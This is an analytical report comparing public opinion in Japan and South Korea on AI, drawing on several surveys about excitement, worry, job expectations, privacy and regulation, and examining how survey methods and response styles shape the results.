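# Japanese and South Korean public opinion on AI risk, jobs and regulation

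## How do people in Japan and South Korea feel about AI, and how far can the surveys be compared?

Japan and South Korea both have shrinking, ageing workforces, and both governments promote AI. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 encourages development and use, and relies mainly on guidance and cooperation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, supports industry and sets requirements for some AI systems. Officials in both countries argue that a smaller workforce makes rapid adoption necessary and strict rules costly. Public opinion matters because neither government can easily make households and small firms adopt a technology they see no need for. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, a March 2026 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, raises this worry about Japan, where political leaders want "the world's most AI-friendly country" but the public is much less enthusiastic.

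### The surveys

Three organisations supply most of the evidence on general attitudes to AI. One of them, the market research company Ipsos (2026), ran its yearly AI Monitor in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It surveyed about 1,000 people in Japan and 500 in South Korea, drawn from online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. The margin of error is about ±3.5 points for Japan and ±5 for South Korea, so if a survey figure for South Korea is 40%, the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 45%. That margin covers only chance, not differences between people who join panels and people who don't. Both societies are ageing, and many older people are not on these panels.

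Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) covered 25 countries, with fieldwork from 8 January to 26 April 2025. Pew interviewed people in Japan and South Korea by telephone, which can reach people who would never join a panel. Pew repeated the survey in 2026 in 37 countries.

The third survey covers only South Korea. Hankook Research, a polling company in Seoul, has asked about AI in most years since 2020. For its 2025 survey of attitudes to AI (한국리서치, *2025년 인공지능 인식조사*, 2025), the company invited 35,245 people from its panel to fill in a web questionnaire between 27 and 30 June. Of these, 2,107 took part and 1,000 (2.8% of those invited) completed it. Quotas and weights matched the sample to the population by region, sex and age. Hankook gives a margin of error of ±3.1 points, but this assumes random sampling, and a quota sample from a panel is not random. The series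 is more useful for following changes from year to year, since the method has the same weaknesses each time.

### The general mood

Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, whether they agree that these products make them nervous, so they can agree with both. In 2026, 74% of South Koreans and 47% of Japanese said they were excited, while 40% of South Koreans and 31% of Japanese said they were nervous. AI products had more benefits than drawbacks according to 67% of South Koreans and 50% of Japanese. The 27-point gap in excitement is too large to be due to chance, and the nine-point gap in nervousness is also wider than the five points or so that chance would ordinarily produce with samples of this size.

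South Koreans are therefore both more excited and more nervous than the Japanese, though the gap in nervousness has narrowed. Between 2023 and 2026, the nervous share rose from 23% to 31% in Japan and fell from 44% to 40% in South Korea. If the 2023 samples were as large as the 2026 ones, the Japanese rise is about twice what chance would explain. The Korean fall may be due to chance, because two samples of 500 can easily differ by six points when opinion hasn't changed.

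Pew instead asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and respondents chose one of three answers. In South Korea, 16% were more concerned than excited, 22% were more excited than concerned, and 61% felt both equally. In Japan, 28% were more concerned, 16% were more excited, and 55% felt both equally. South Korea had the smallest concerned share of all 25 countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives medians across the countries of 34% more concerned and 16% more excited, so Japan's concerned share was below the median and its excited share matched it.

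The 2026 wave brought little change in South Korea and some in Japan. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) reported growing awareness of AI and, in some places, growing concern. According to a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), South Korea remained one of the few countries where more people are excited than concerned, with 21% excited. The summary also lists Japan, Poland, Sweden, Brazil and Australia as countries where concern has risen most noticeably among the young. This second-hand account gives no percentage for young Japanese, but it agrees with the direction of the Ipsos trend, and Ipsos surveyed different people by a different method.

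Any such rise starts from a low level. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 12% of Japanese in Generation Z, roughly those born from the late 1990s onwards, called the dangers of AI "very serious". Japan and Thailand tied for the lowest share in the comparison, while the figure was 40% in the United States and India.

Hankook asked South Koreans about six feelings separately, which gives more detail on their mixture of excitement and nervousness about AI. Curiosity (82%) and expectation (79%) were the most common, but 63% also felt suspicion and 60% felt fear. Fewer felt friendliness towards AI (47%) or hostility (37%). Most of these figures have barely changed since 2023, but friendliness has risen ten points from 37%, while fear has not fallen.

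Fear of AI varies widely with age. Among South Koreans aged 18 to 29, 46% felt it, compared with 66% of people in their fifties and 66% of those aged 70 and over. The oldest group was also hopeful, with 86% reporting expectation, compared with 78% of the youngest. With about 150 people in each group, the gap in fear is unlikely to be chance, but the gap in expectation could be. Two thirds of people under 30 said AI was having a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 52% of all respondents. But when Hankook Research asked about the effect on Korean society, people aged 70 and over were the most positive, at 86%, compared with 66% of those under 30.

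Hankook also found that South Koreans interested in AI were more likely than the uninterested to report both expectation (86% against 57%) and fear (62% against 53%). If people in Japan are less engaged with AI, that could explain why they report low levels of both excitement and nervousness.

### Calm or pessimistic?

Commentators have mostly described that pattern as pessimism. The Sasakawa article uses 2024 Ipsos data, republished in Stanford University's yearly AI Index, and describes Japanese opinion as "strikingly pessimistic", close to that of several Western countries and far from the optimism of China, despite a slight improvement since 2022. The position looked much the same a year later. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the corresponding chapter of the next AI Index, reports agreement with eight Ipsos statements in more than 30 countries, and Japan had some of the lowest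 rates on all eight.

Low agreement with "AI makes me excited" may be pessimism, but the eight statements also include "AI makes me nervous", and low agreement with that is surely not pessimism. The comparison with the West also fails on nervousness, because Australians and New Zealanders are about as unexcited as the Japanese and twice as nervous. The table gives Ipsos's 2026 percentages for both statements in eight Asia-Pacific countries, with their difference and sum.

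| Country | Excited | Nervous | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | +34 | 114 |
| Malaysia | 71 | 53 | +18 | 124 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | +16 | 78 |
| India | 79 | 63 | +16 | 142 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | +16 | 138 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | +3 | 119 |
| New Zealand | 40 | 65 | −25 | 105 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | −31 | 103 |

Japan has about the same balance of the two feelings as India and Thailand, which are not usually called pessimistic. But it is the only one of the eight countries where the two shares add up to less than 100% (last column), so at least 22% of Japanese respondents agreed with neither statement. In South Korea the shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 14% must have agreed with both. Japan can fairly be called pessimistic based on the first column or calm based on the second, but "lukewarm" would describe the two together better.

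These results may partly reflect habits of answering rather than opinion. Survey researchers use the term response style for a tendency, such as avoiding strong agreement, that affects people's answers whatever the question. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (1995), Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found that Japanese and Taiwanese secondary-school students chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than American and Canadian students did. Their study had no Korean group.

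Pew's 2025 data show signs of the same pattern in both countries. South Koreans and Japanese chose the middle answer, equally concerned and excited, more often than people anywhere else in the survey. Pew also asked how far people trust the United States, the European Union, China and their own country to regulate AI, on a scale from "a lot of trust" to "no trust at all". When asked about the United States, only 9% of Japanese chose either end of the scale, the lowest share of the 25 countries, followed by 18% of South Koreans. The two countries also had the lowest shares when people were asked about the European Union and about their own country. Many Japanese said they were not sure, which partly explains these results. But 39% of Japanese and 29% of South Koreans had no trust at all in China, which suggests that people in both countries do give strong answers when they hold strong views.

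Response style probably lowers the Japanese figures in the Ipsos survey, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap between Japan and South Korea. South Koreans also prefer middle answers in Pew's data, yet they readily agree with Ipsos's statements. Ipsos counts everyone who agrees, however mildly, so avoiding strong answers would not be enough to lower Japan's figures. Japanese respondents would have to be reluctant to agree at all. The share of Japanese who say they are nervous is about three quarters of the South Korean share. If reluctance to agree alone explained that difference, the same reluctance among South Koreans would lower their excited share from 74% to about 57%. Japan's share is 47%, so the Japanese do seem to be less excited. This is a rough estimate, and the Japanese word chosen for "excited" could account for some of the remaining ten points.

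The form of the question matters at least as much. Excitement separates the two countries by 27 points in the Ipsos survey but by only six in Pew's, which counts people as excited only if their excitement outweighs their concern. Pew's middle group also differs from the people who told Ipsos they were both excited and nervous. Only 40% of South Koreans and 31% of Japanese told Ipsos they were nervous, so no more than that can have agreed with both statements, yet 61% and 55% chose Pew's middle answer. Even allowing for the different years and for the difference between "nervous" and "concerned", that middle group must include many people with no strong feeling either way. Percentages from the two surveys therefore can't be compared directly. The order of the countries on excitement is more reliable, since both surveys found South Koreans more excited than Japanese even though one was conducted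 by telephone and the other online, and only one used a forced choice. The surveys differ on which country is more worried, with South Koreans more often nervous in the Ipsos survey and Japanese more often mainly concerned in Pew's.

Another possible explanation is how much people know about AI. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 48% of Japanese said they had a good understanding of AI, the lowest share of the 32 countries. But this question also asked people to agree with a statement, and modesty may have lowered the figure. When Pew Research Center asked how much people had heard or read about AI, 53% of Japanese answered "a lot", the highest share of its 25 countries, compared with only 21% of South Koreans. The Japanese seem to have heard a lot about AI but don't claim to understand it well. Within South Korea, Poushter and colleagues found that 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly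 excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. If the same relationship held between countries, the Japanese would be more excited about AI than South Koreans.

Low use is the most practical of the three causes that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation proposes. In an OECD comparison, about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, against 30% to 55% in the other countries with data. Around 40% of people who did not use AI said they did not need it. The foundation's article acknowledges that causation may run both ways, since people who expect little from a tool have little reason to try it. Hankook's figures also complicate the explanation. In the year to June 2024, 68% of South Koreans under 30 had used a conversational AI service, compared with only one or two in ten of those aged 50 and over. Yet in 2025 the older groups had expectations of AI as high as those of the young, and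 were more afraid of it. If low use had the same effect in Japan, it would make people more nervous, but there is little nervousness there. Low use fits better with the indifference of people who see no place for AI in their lives.

The foundation's other two causes are a bleak economic outlook and low trust in institutions. The Korean results count against the first, because South Koreans are among the most pessimistic people in Pew's 2026 survey about what AI will do to jobs but are still excited about AI. Low trust fits the surveys better, because fewer Japanese than South Koreans trust their own country to regulate AI. The evidence for both causes is correlational, and much of it concerns attitudes to government or business in general.

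Japanese opinion may also be less settled than the word "pessimism" suggests. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) calls Japan "a case study in AI trust takeoff". But the company tracks trust in commercial brands such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which is narrower than opinion of AI as a whole. People can come to rely on a product while growing more uneasy about the technology behind it, and both seem to be happening in Japan. In South Korea, friendliness towards AI has likewise grown without any drop in fear.

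## What do they expect AI to do to jobs and incomes?

South Koreans are excited about AI, but most expect it to cut jobs. In Pew's 2026 survey, Lippert and colleagues asked people in 37 countries how AI would affect jobs in their country over the next 20 years, and 76% of South Koreans and 49% of Japanese expected job losses. People who expect job losses nationally may still feel safe in their own jobs, and they may not expect the gap between rich and poor to grow. Polls often fail to separate these expectations, and Japan and South Korea differ much more on some of them than on others. The table gives the 2026 results on jobs from Pew and from the Ipsos AI Monitor.

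| Expectation | Survey | Who answered | South Korea (%) | Japan (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer jobs in the country over 20 years | Pew | Adults | 76 | 49 | 27 |
| AI will make the job market worse in 3–5 years | Ipsos | Adults | 55 | 31 | 24 |
| AI will make the job market better in 3–5 years | Ipsos | Adults | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| AI is likely to change how I do my job | Ipsos | Workers | 58 | 46 | 12 |
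| AI is likely to replace my job within five years | Ipsos | Workers | 40 | 36 | 4 |

South Koreans are far more pessimistic than the Japanese about the national job market, but workers in the two countries see nearly the same risk to their own jobs.

### Jobs in the country

In Pew's survey, 76% of both South Koreans and Australians expected AI to cut jobs, the highest share of any country, according to АПН. That compares with 71% in the United States, 68% in Greece, 61% in Canada and Britain, and 60% in France. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs (27%) than to cut them (26%). *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. South Korea is an extreme case of that pattern, but in Japan, also a rich country,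 only 49% expected job losses, 11 points below France.

Ipsos asked whether AI would make the job market better or worse over the next three to five years, rather than asking about the number of jobs. South Koreans who expected a worse job market outnumbered those who expected a better one by almost four to one. In Japan the ratio was less than two to one. The most common answer there, at 35%, was that AI would make no difference, and another 17% gave no opinion.

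Some of the gap between the countries may come from the Japanese preference for middle answers. Counting only the people who expected the job market to change reduces the gap from 24 points to 15. Of those people, 80% of South Koreans and 65% of Japanese expected it to get worse, so the Japanese are clearly pessimistic on this measure too.

Both countries look less pessimistic in the Ipsos survey than in Pew's, by 21 points in South Korea and 18 in Japan. The obvious reason is the time horizon, since someone who doubts that AI will affect employment much by 2031 may still expect it to have cut jobs by 2046. The wording probably matters too, because a job market can get worse through lower pay or harder competition even if the number of jobs stays the same, and it can stay healthy as the number falls if employers are short of workers.

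Across Pew's international survey, young people were more likely than older people to expect AI to destroy jobs, even though older people were more concerned about AI in daily life. Being at ease with the technology evidently does not make people optimistic about employment. If young South Koreans follow this pattern, they are the age group most likely to expect job losses, despite reporting the least fear of AI in Hankook's survey.

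### People's own jobs

The shares of South Korean and Japanese workers who think AI is likely to replace their job differ by four points, which is well within the margin of error. The 12-point gap on whether AI will change how they work is probably real. Even if only 300 of the South Koreans and 600 of the Japanese in the Ipsos sample had jobs, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points.

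In South Korea, 40% of workers expected AI to replace their job, while a larger share of adults (55%) expected it to worsen the job market. In Japan, the figures were 36% of workers and 31% of adults, which are too close, and from groups too different, for their order to mean much. Still, it is odd that more than a third of Japanese workers expected AI to take their job when most adults didn't expect the job market to get worse.

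Japanese employment practices may explain this. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs*, a study of Japan, found no clear evidence that AI was significantly reducing the number of jobs, and argued that AI may cause fewer job losses there than elsewhere because of long-term employment and chronic labour shortages. Employers that keep staff for decades can move them to other work when AI takes over their tasks. Japanese workers who say AI will replace "my job" may therefore expect to lose their current role but stay employed, and the Ipsos question does not distinguish this from unemployment.

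Expectations in Japan also depend on the kind of job. Many Japanese workers, especially those in high-skilled occupations, told the OECD that AI was more likely to create jobs than destroy them over the next ten years. They also expected the skills their jobs require to change significantly. The OECD contrasts them with AI users who have low incomes or non-regular jobs (part-time, temporary or agency work), who were concerned about their jobs. Their concern fits the OECD's explanation, because non-regular workers have less of the protection that long-term employment gives.

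S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports a much higher figure for South Korea than Ipsos's 40%, with 67% of South Koreans agreeing that they feared AI "could someday eliminate my job". The company surveyed 1,000 adults with internet access in June 2025. Its statement is much easier to agree with than the Ipsos one, because it requires only that job loss is possible at some point, while Ipsos asked whether it was likely within five years. S&P Global also surveyed internet users in general, some of whom may not have had a job.

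Most of the South Koreans who agreed also did so only mildly. In India 32% agreed strongly, which S&P Global says is more than double the share in any other country surveyed. So fewer than 16% of South Koreans agreed strongly, and at least 51% agreed only somewhat. The 67% is best read as the share of South Koreans who can imagine AI taking their job and don't like the idea, not as the share of workers who expect to lose their jobs.

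S&P Global used the same statement everywhere, so the wording cannot explain why South Koreans were more afraid than people in some other countries. Only 47% of Chinese and 45% of American internet users agreed with it, while Indians (68%) were level with South Koreans. Yet in Pew's survey, Americans are almost as pessimistic as South Koreans about national employment. Americans seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs, while South Koreans also worry about their own.

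South Koreans' fear hardly varies with age. About seven in ten people aged 25 to 44 agreed with S&P Global's statement, as did 67% of those aged 55 and over. In the United States, agreement fell from 55% at ages 18 to 24 to 35% at 55 and over. Education made little difference to the answers, and S&P Global found no link with household income, although experts expect AI to affect office work more than manual work.

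Few Japanese workers have much experience of AI in their own jobs. Toshihiro Okubo's research group at Keio University and the research institute NIRA surveyed 10,502 workers online in August 2025. *第3回デジタル経済・社会に関する就業者実態調査(速報)* (大久保, 2025), published that October, reports that 22% used generative AI at work at least once a month. Only 6% used it almost every day, and about two thirds had never used it for work. Regular users mainly searched for information or wrote, summarised and edited text. Fewer than 10% of them used it for sales and customer support, or for managing people.

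Of the regular users, 78% said AI made them more efficient, 20% noticed no change and 2% said it made them less efficient. The share reporting an improvement of 30% or more rose from 10% to 12% between December 2024 and the summer of 2025. These are workers' own estimates, and they skew positive because people who find a tool useless tend to stop using it.

The published Keio–NIRA results do not cover fear of job loss, but they show that 22% of Japanese workers use AI regularly at work, fewer than the 36% in the Ipsos survey who think AI is likely to replace their job. If both percentages held for the same workers at the same time, at least 14% of workers would expect AI to replace them without using it regularly. AI use at work has been growing, so the true minimum in spring 2026 was probably somewhat lower. Even so, a good part of Japanese workers' expectations about replacement must come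 from the news, colleagues or employers rather than regular use.

### The gap between rich and poor

South Koreans were more likely than people in any other country Pew surveyed to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. АПН reports a share of 54% in South Korea, followed by Australia (52%), the United States (46%), Greece (42%) and Canada (41%). Japan is not among these five, so its share was presumably no higher than Canada's. In all 37 countries, more people expected AI to widen the gap than to narrow it. The share expecting it to narrow the gap was 10% or less in most countries and highest in Pakistan, at 24%.

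The share of South Koreans who expect AI to increase inequality is 22 points lower than the share who expect it to cut jobs, so at least 22% must expect job losses without expecting more inequality. They may think that well-paid people will lose jobs too, or that the government will compensate those who lose out.

In a June 2025 Hankook Research survey, 68% of South Koreans agreed that advances in AI would worsen the gap between rich and poor, and 27% disagreed. Pew's lower figure of 54% in 2026 does not show that concern fell, because the questions differed. Hankook asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to attract agreement, while Pew's respondents could also say that the gap would narrow.

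Concern about inequality isn't clearly rising either. About two thirds of South Koreans have this worry, roughly the same share as before ChatGPT existed. Hankook describes concern as having grown since 2024, from 64% to 68%, but a four-point change between two samples of 1,000 could be chance. The figure was also 68% in 2023, and it was 70% in 2020, when the survey offered no "don't know" option.

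Hankook suggests that unequal use could itself widen the gap, because the people who use conversational AI are mainly young, university-educated or well off. Its income figures give this some support. In households earning at least 6 million won a month, 57% of people said AI was having a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 47% in households earning less than 3 million. In the richer group, 82% noticed progress in AI in daily life, compared with 68% in the poorer group. A year earlier, the figures were 80% and 77%. The income groups are smaller than the full sample, so this one-year change needs confirming.

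Yet 71% of people in poorer households were positive about AI's effect on Korean society, about the same as in richer ones (70%). Poorer people seem to accept that the country benefits from AI while seeing less of the benefit themselves.

### Why are South Koreans both excited and worried?

Many South Koreans must be both excited about AI and worried about its effect on jobs, rather than split into two opposed camps. In the Ipsos survey, 74% were excited about AI products and 55% expected a worse job market, so at least 29% were in both groups. Pew's 2026 survey provides stronger evidence, since 76% of South Koreans expected job losses but fewer than 21% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. More than half must therefore expect AI to cut jobs without being mainly concerned about it.

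A person can enjoy using a chatbot and expect it to improve life while thinking that employers will use the same technology to hire fewer people. In Hankook's survey, 76% said AI would raise the quality of life and 68% said it would increase inequality, so at least 44% said both. The fact that these views are compatible doesn't explain why South Koreans combine them more than the Japanese do.

Heavier use of AI explains the excitement better than the worry. Hankook Research found that people who noticed progress in AI in their daily lives were more likely than those who did not to feel expectation (83% against 65%) and somewhat more likely to feel fear (62% against 53%). If everyone felt as the people who had not noticed progress did, expectation would fall from 79% to 65%, but fear would fall only from 60% to 53%. These feelings concern AI in general, so the effect on worry about jobs could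 be different. But two other findings cast doubt on heavier use as an explanation for that worry too. Older South Koreans use AI much less than the young but are about as afraid for their jobs. S&P Global also found that the use of generative AI had grown about as fast in China as in South Korea, while fear for one's own job was 20 points lower in China.

Competition for entry-level jobs may also explain South Korean worry, though the surveys give little direct support for this. S&P Global notes that companies are using AI to replace employees especially in jobs that don't require much experience, and young people in Pew's survey were more likely to expect job losses. But if such competition were the main reason, fear should be much stronger among the young, and people over 55 are almost as afraid for their jobs as those aged 25 to 44. That comparison leaves out people under 25, many of whom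 are looking for a first job, and doesn't show whether older people are thinking of their children's prospects when they predict what AI will do to the job market.

There is better evidence for employment security as an explanation, though only from Japan. The OECD found concern among the workers with the least secure jobs, as one would expect if security reduces worry. The Ipsos results also fit if security means confidence in finding other work. Japanese workers are about as likely as South Korean workers to think AI will replace their present job, but the Japanese public is much less likely to expect a worse job market. Asking people what they would do if AI took over their job would test this directly. Labour shortages alone cannot explain the difference, because South Korea's workforce is shrinking too.

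## Which risks worry them, and do they want AI regulated?

Japanese and South Koreans differ much less on disinformation than on jobs. In the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, 43% of South Koreans and 44% of Japanese expected AI to increase disinformation. More South Koreans were pessimistic about the job market than about disinformation, while the reverse was true in Japan.

### The risks people name

Privacy was the most common of three worries about AI that Hankook Research asked South Koreans about in June 2025. 77% agreed that advances in AI would make invasions of privacy a bigger problem. Fewer expected a wider gap between rich and poor, and 59% agreed that AI would weaken human abilities. Concern about privacy had risen six points in a year and concern about abilities seven, both more than chance would normally produce with samples of 1,000. The survey included only these three negative statements,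 so people may have bigger worries that it didn't cover.

Japanese users of generative AI have similar concerns. The Consumer Commission, an advisory body in Japan's Cabinet Office, surveyed them online in February 2026. It first screened 30,001 people aged 10 and over, of whom 55% had used generative AI, and then questioned 1,442 users. 客観日本's news article *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成 AI調査* reports that about 60% worried about the spread of false information, and similar shares worried about privacy and about a decline in people's ability to think and judge. The commission questioned equal numbers from each of seven age groups, so the totals may not match the views of Japanese users as a whole. The results also exclude people who avoid AI, perhaps because it worries them.

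Far fewer users reported any harm to themselves. When asked about bad effects on their own lives, 46% reported none, and 23% said they relied on AI too much and spent less time thinking for themselves. That second figure was higher among teenagers, at 40% of boys and 44% of girls. Teenagers were also the most likely to say they wanted to check the safety and risks first and use AI cautiously (43% of boys and 47% of girls, against 32% of all users). Overall, 57% of users said generative AI had made their lives better, and 1.5% said it had made them worse.

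This caution among teenagers differs from general unease about AI, which is more common among older Japanese. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that 38% of Japanese aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 14% of those under 35. Young people who use AI a lot may notice particular faults in it and still like it.

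The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 47 countries in 2024, asking how concerned they were about 13 possible harms from AI. The top concern in both Japan and South Korea was either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, as in almost every other country. South Korea ranked near the middle for concern about cybersecurity, while Japan ranked fifth-lowest.

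Yet the same study found that 70% of Japanese felt worried about AI, more than double the 31% who told Ipsos in 2026 that AI products made them nervous. The scoring probably explains much of the gap. The University of Melbourne and KPMG counted everyone who felt at least "moderately" worried, the middle of five answers. The Japanese habit of choosing middle answers therefore raises their figure, while a reluctance to agree would lower the Ipsos figure. The true level of worry probably lies between the two.

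In Japan, 37% of people felt at least moderately excited, compared with 75% in South Korea. This gap is more convincing because, under the same scoring, a preference for middle answers should have raised the Japanese figure. Among the 17 countries with earlier data, excitement had grown since 2022 only in South Korea, where it was 57% that year.

The Hankook, Melbourne–KPMG and GlobeScan surveys don't show whether people in Japan or South Korea fear the extreme risks that some AI researchers warn about, such as people losing control of AI systems or AI causing a catastrophe. Neither risk is among Hankook's three statements or the 13 harms in the Melbourne–KPMG study. The closest items are "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use", which most people would take to mean more ordinary problems. GlobeScan found that few young Japanese call the dangers of AI "very serious", but the finding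 doesn't show which dangers they had in mind.

### What the two laws require

Japan's AI Promotion Act places few firm duties on companies. It asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and puts a headquarters led by the prime minister in charge of a national AI plan. Officials can investigate when AI harms people's rights and can issue guidance, but the act contains no fines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation says experts describe Japan's approach as "light" regulation combined with public investment.

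South Korea's AI Basic Act goes further by requiring companies to label AI-generated content and tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which means systems used in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Providers of high-impact systems must also manage risks and ensure that a person can oversee the system. Fines can reach 30 million won, a small sum for a large company, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

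### Do people want more rules?

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 84% of South Koreans said that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI, which South Korean law now partly requires. In Japan, 68% said so, the lowest share among the 32 countries. Japan's AI Promotion Act does not require such disclosure.

The 16-point gap may not reflect any real difference in demand for regulation. The rough allowance for reluctance to agree still left a gap in excitement, but here it would lower the South Korean figure from 84% to about 65%, slightly below Japan's. Other questions, shown in the table, suggest that the Japanese want rules at least as much as South Koreans do.

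| Question | Survey | South Korea (%) | Japan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products should have to disclose their use of AI | Ipsos, 2026 | 84 | 68 |
| Regulation of AI is needed | University of Melbourne and KPMG | about 65 | about 70 |
| Current rules and safeguards are adequate | University of Melbourne and KPMG | 37 | 23 |
| Current rules and safeguards are not adequate | University of Melbourne and KPMG | 38 | 50 |

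The shares of Japanese and South Koreans who think AI needs regulation are both near the 47-country average of 70%, and too close to each other to say which is higher. The two countries differ much more on whether existing rules are good enough. Only 23% of Japanese thought so, tied for lowest with Finland and New Zealand, while South Koreans were evenly split.

The Japanese seem more dissatisfied than South Koreans with the protection they have. Response style can't easily explain that difference. Reluctance to agree would lower the share of Japanese who call the rules adequate, but it would not raise the share who disagree, which was 12 points higher than in South Korea. A preference for neutral answers would lower both shares.

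It is less clear what they are dissatisfied with. The survey took place before Japan passed the AI Promotion Act and before South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force, so neither result measures opinion of the present law. In both countries, fewer than 17% were aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI, so their answers probably reflect whether they felt protected more than what they thought of particular rules.

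Passing a law may not change that feeling quickly. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people in countries covered by the European Union's AI Act were no more likely than people in other rich countries to think regulation was adequate, or to know that it existed. The EU law had entered into force by then, but companies did not yet have to comply. South Korea could be a better test, because its disclosure rules affect products people use every day.

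Since 2023, Hankook has asked South Koreans whether their country is well prepared for the problems AI may cause. In 2025, 50% said it was poorly prepared, 23% said it was well prepared and 27% didn't know. Hankook introduced the question by telling people that AI was causing, or was likely to cause, new problems, which may have encouraged critical answers. But that introduction can't explain changes over time if Hankook used it every year.

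Between 2024 and 2025 the share saying "poorly prepared" fell from 60% to 50%. The share who didn't know rose by six points, and the share saying "well prepared" rose by only three, which could be chance, so most of the change seems to be from criticism to uncertainty. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act between the two surveys, and a new president took office a few weeks before the second. Either event might have improved people's opinion. Only 12% had called the country well prepared in 2023, so the longer trend is more encouraging for the government.

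South Koreans who notice progress in AI in their daily lives were more likely than those who don't to say the country was poorly prepared (52% against 46%). They were also slightly more likely to say it was well prepared. Contact with AI appears to make people more likely to have an opinion, but not a more favourable one.

### Whom do they trust?

People can want AI regulated without trusting those who would write the rules. The table gives the 2025 results from Poushter and colleagues on this trust, combining "a lot" with "some" and "not too much" with "none".

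| Regulator | South Korea: trust (%) | Distrust (%) | Not sure (%) | Japan: trust (%) | Distrust (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 | 29 | 15 | 41 | 39 | 21 |
| European Union | 53 | 24 | 24 | 43 | 21 | 37 |
| United States | 58 | 26 | 16 | 41 | 32 | 27 |
| China | 21 | 62 | 17 | 7 | 73 | 20 |

In South Korea, 55% of people trust their own country to regulate AI, almost twice the share who don't. In Japan the two groups are about the same size. The interviews took place while South Korea's president was suspended from office or soon after the president's removal in April 2025, so the 55% is hard to read as approval of the government at the time.

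The Japanese are about as likely to trust the European Union or the United States to regulate AI as they are to trust their own country. They are much less likely to distrust the EU than Japan, but many have no opinion of the EU. Among those with an opinion, about two thirds trust the EU and about half trust Japan. South Koreans trust the EU, the United States and their own country about equally.

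Japanese people are less excited about AI than South Koreans, but this explains only a small part of the 14-point gap in trust in their own country to regulate it. In both countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to have this trust than those who were mainly concerned (52% against 32% in Japan, and 66% against 40% in South Korea). But South Koreans were more trusting at every level of excitement. If Japan had South Korea's mix of excited, concerned and undecided people, and each group kept its present level of trust, the share of Japanese who trust their country to regulate AI would rise only from 41% to about 43%. The rest of the gap must have some other cause, such as trust in government more generally.

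The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a similar difference in views of governments' own use of AI. In 13 countries, including Japan but not South Korea, at least half of people had little confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest.

Trust in companies is no higher. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 36% of South Koreans and 30% of Japanese trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. This six-point gap could easily come from reluctance to agree with survey statements. The low South Korean figure is more striking because 74% of South Koreans say AI products excite them. At least 38% are therefore excited by the products but don't agree that the companies will protect their data, which fits the widespread worry about privacy in Hankook's survey.

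The share of Japanese willing to rely on what AI systems tell them fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024, the largest drop among the 17 countries with figures for both years. Safeguards might restore some trust. On average, 69% of Japanese said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with protections such as accuracy checks, human intervention and clear responsibility for mistakes. That was the lowest share of the 47 countries, but far above the 28% who were willing to trust AI as it was.

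### What would people give up for regulation?

People give nothing up by telling an interviewer that AI should have more rules. The questions discussed so far did not mention possible drawbacks such as higher prices, slower innovation or products that never reach the market, and people who know of no existing AI law are unlikely to think of these themselves. A majority in favour of regulation may therefore include many people who would oppose a particular rule once they learned what it involved.

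Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a question that made people prioritise either advancing science, medicine and other fields or protecting industries through regulation. Ipsos (2026) asked it in a survey for Google in 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025, with about 1,000 people each in Japan and South Korea. About 70% of South Koreans and 67% of Japanese chose advancing these fields, well above the overall figure of 58%.

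This shows that support for regulation has limits, but the question was a poor test of it. It set medical progress, which most people value, against "protecting industries", which sounds like a favour to business. It did not mention privacy, disinformation or safety, the usual reasons for wanting rules. The published text discusses a different question about jobs, so the chart's short labels are the only guide to this question's wording. Google, which paid for the survey, also has an interest in light regulation.

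The answers also do not contradict the majorities for regulation. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least a third in each country would have said both that AI needs regulation and that science should come before protecting industries. A person could consistently want AI products labelled and personal data protected while opposing rules that shield existing firms from competition. A better test would present a specific safeguard with a stated drawback, such as a labelling requirement that delays new products by six months.

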